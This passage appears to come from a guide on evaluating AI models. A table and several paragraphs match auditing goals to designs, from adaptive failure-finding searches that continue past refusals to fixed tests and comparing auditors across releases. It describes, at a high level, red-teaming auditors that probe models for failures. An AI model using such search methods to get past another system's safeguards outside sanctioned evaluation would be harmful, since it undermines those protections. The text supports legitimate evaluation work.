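| Finding failures | Free adaptive search, with rollback and several auditors | The failures and the number of attempts |
| Estimating a rate | Fixed test on new cases, or a frozen auditor with one branch per case | The rate, its interval and the kind of case |
| Ranking models | The same fixed items for every model, built from equally thorough searches of each | Differences in rates, with intervals |
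| Tracking one model over time | A core of unchanged fixed items, plus a new search for each release | Both trends, and any change of auditor |

Many of the safeguards would hinder a search for failures. An auditor that can't change its approach after a refusal will find fewer failures, and equal budgets make little sense when one model is about to control real systems and another isn't. For such a search, the evaluator needs only to log the attempts and confirm that each reported failure is real.

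Estimating how often a failure occurs in use also requires cases that resemble use. Evaluators can sample these from real conversations if they have access, or combine the failure rate on a fixed test with a separate estimate of how often the situation arises. Comparing models is easier, because a test can overstate every model's failure rate and still rank them correctly.

Tracking a model over time is difficult because auditors improve too. If a new auditor succeeds with 30% of seeds on this year's model and last year's auditor succeeded with 30% on last year's, the model may have become harder to break while the auditor became better at breaking it. Running the new auditor on last year's model would show whether this happened. A success rate of 45%, for example, would mean that the model had improved. Evaluators therefore need access to old models, including some that developers may have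 stopped offering.
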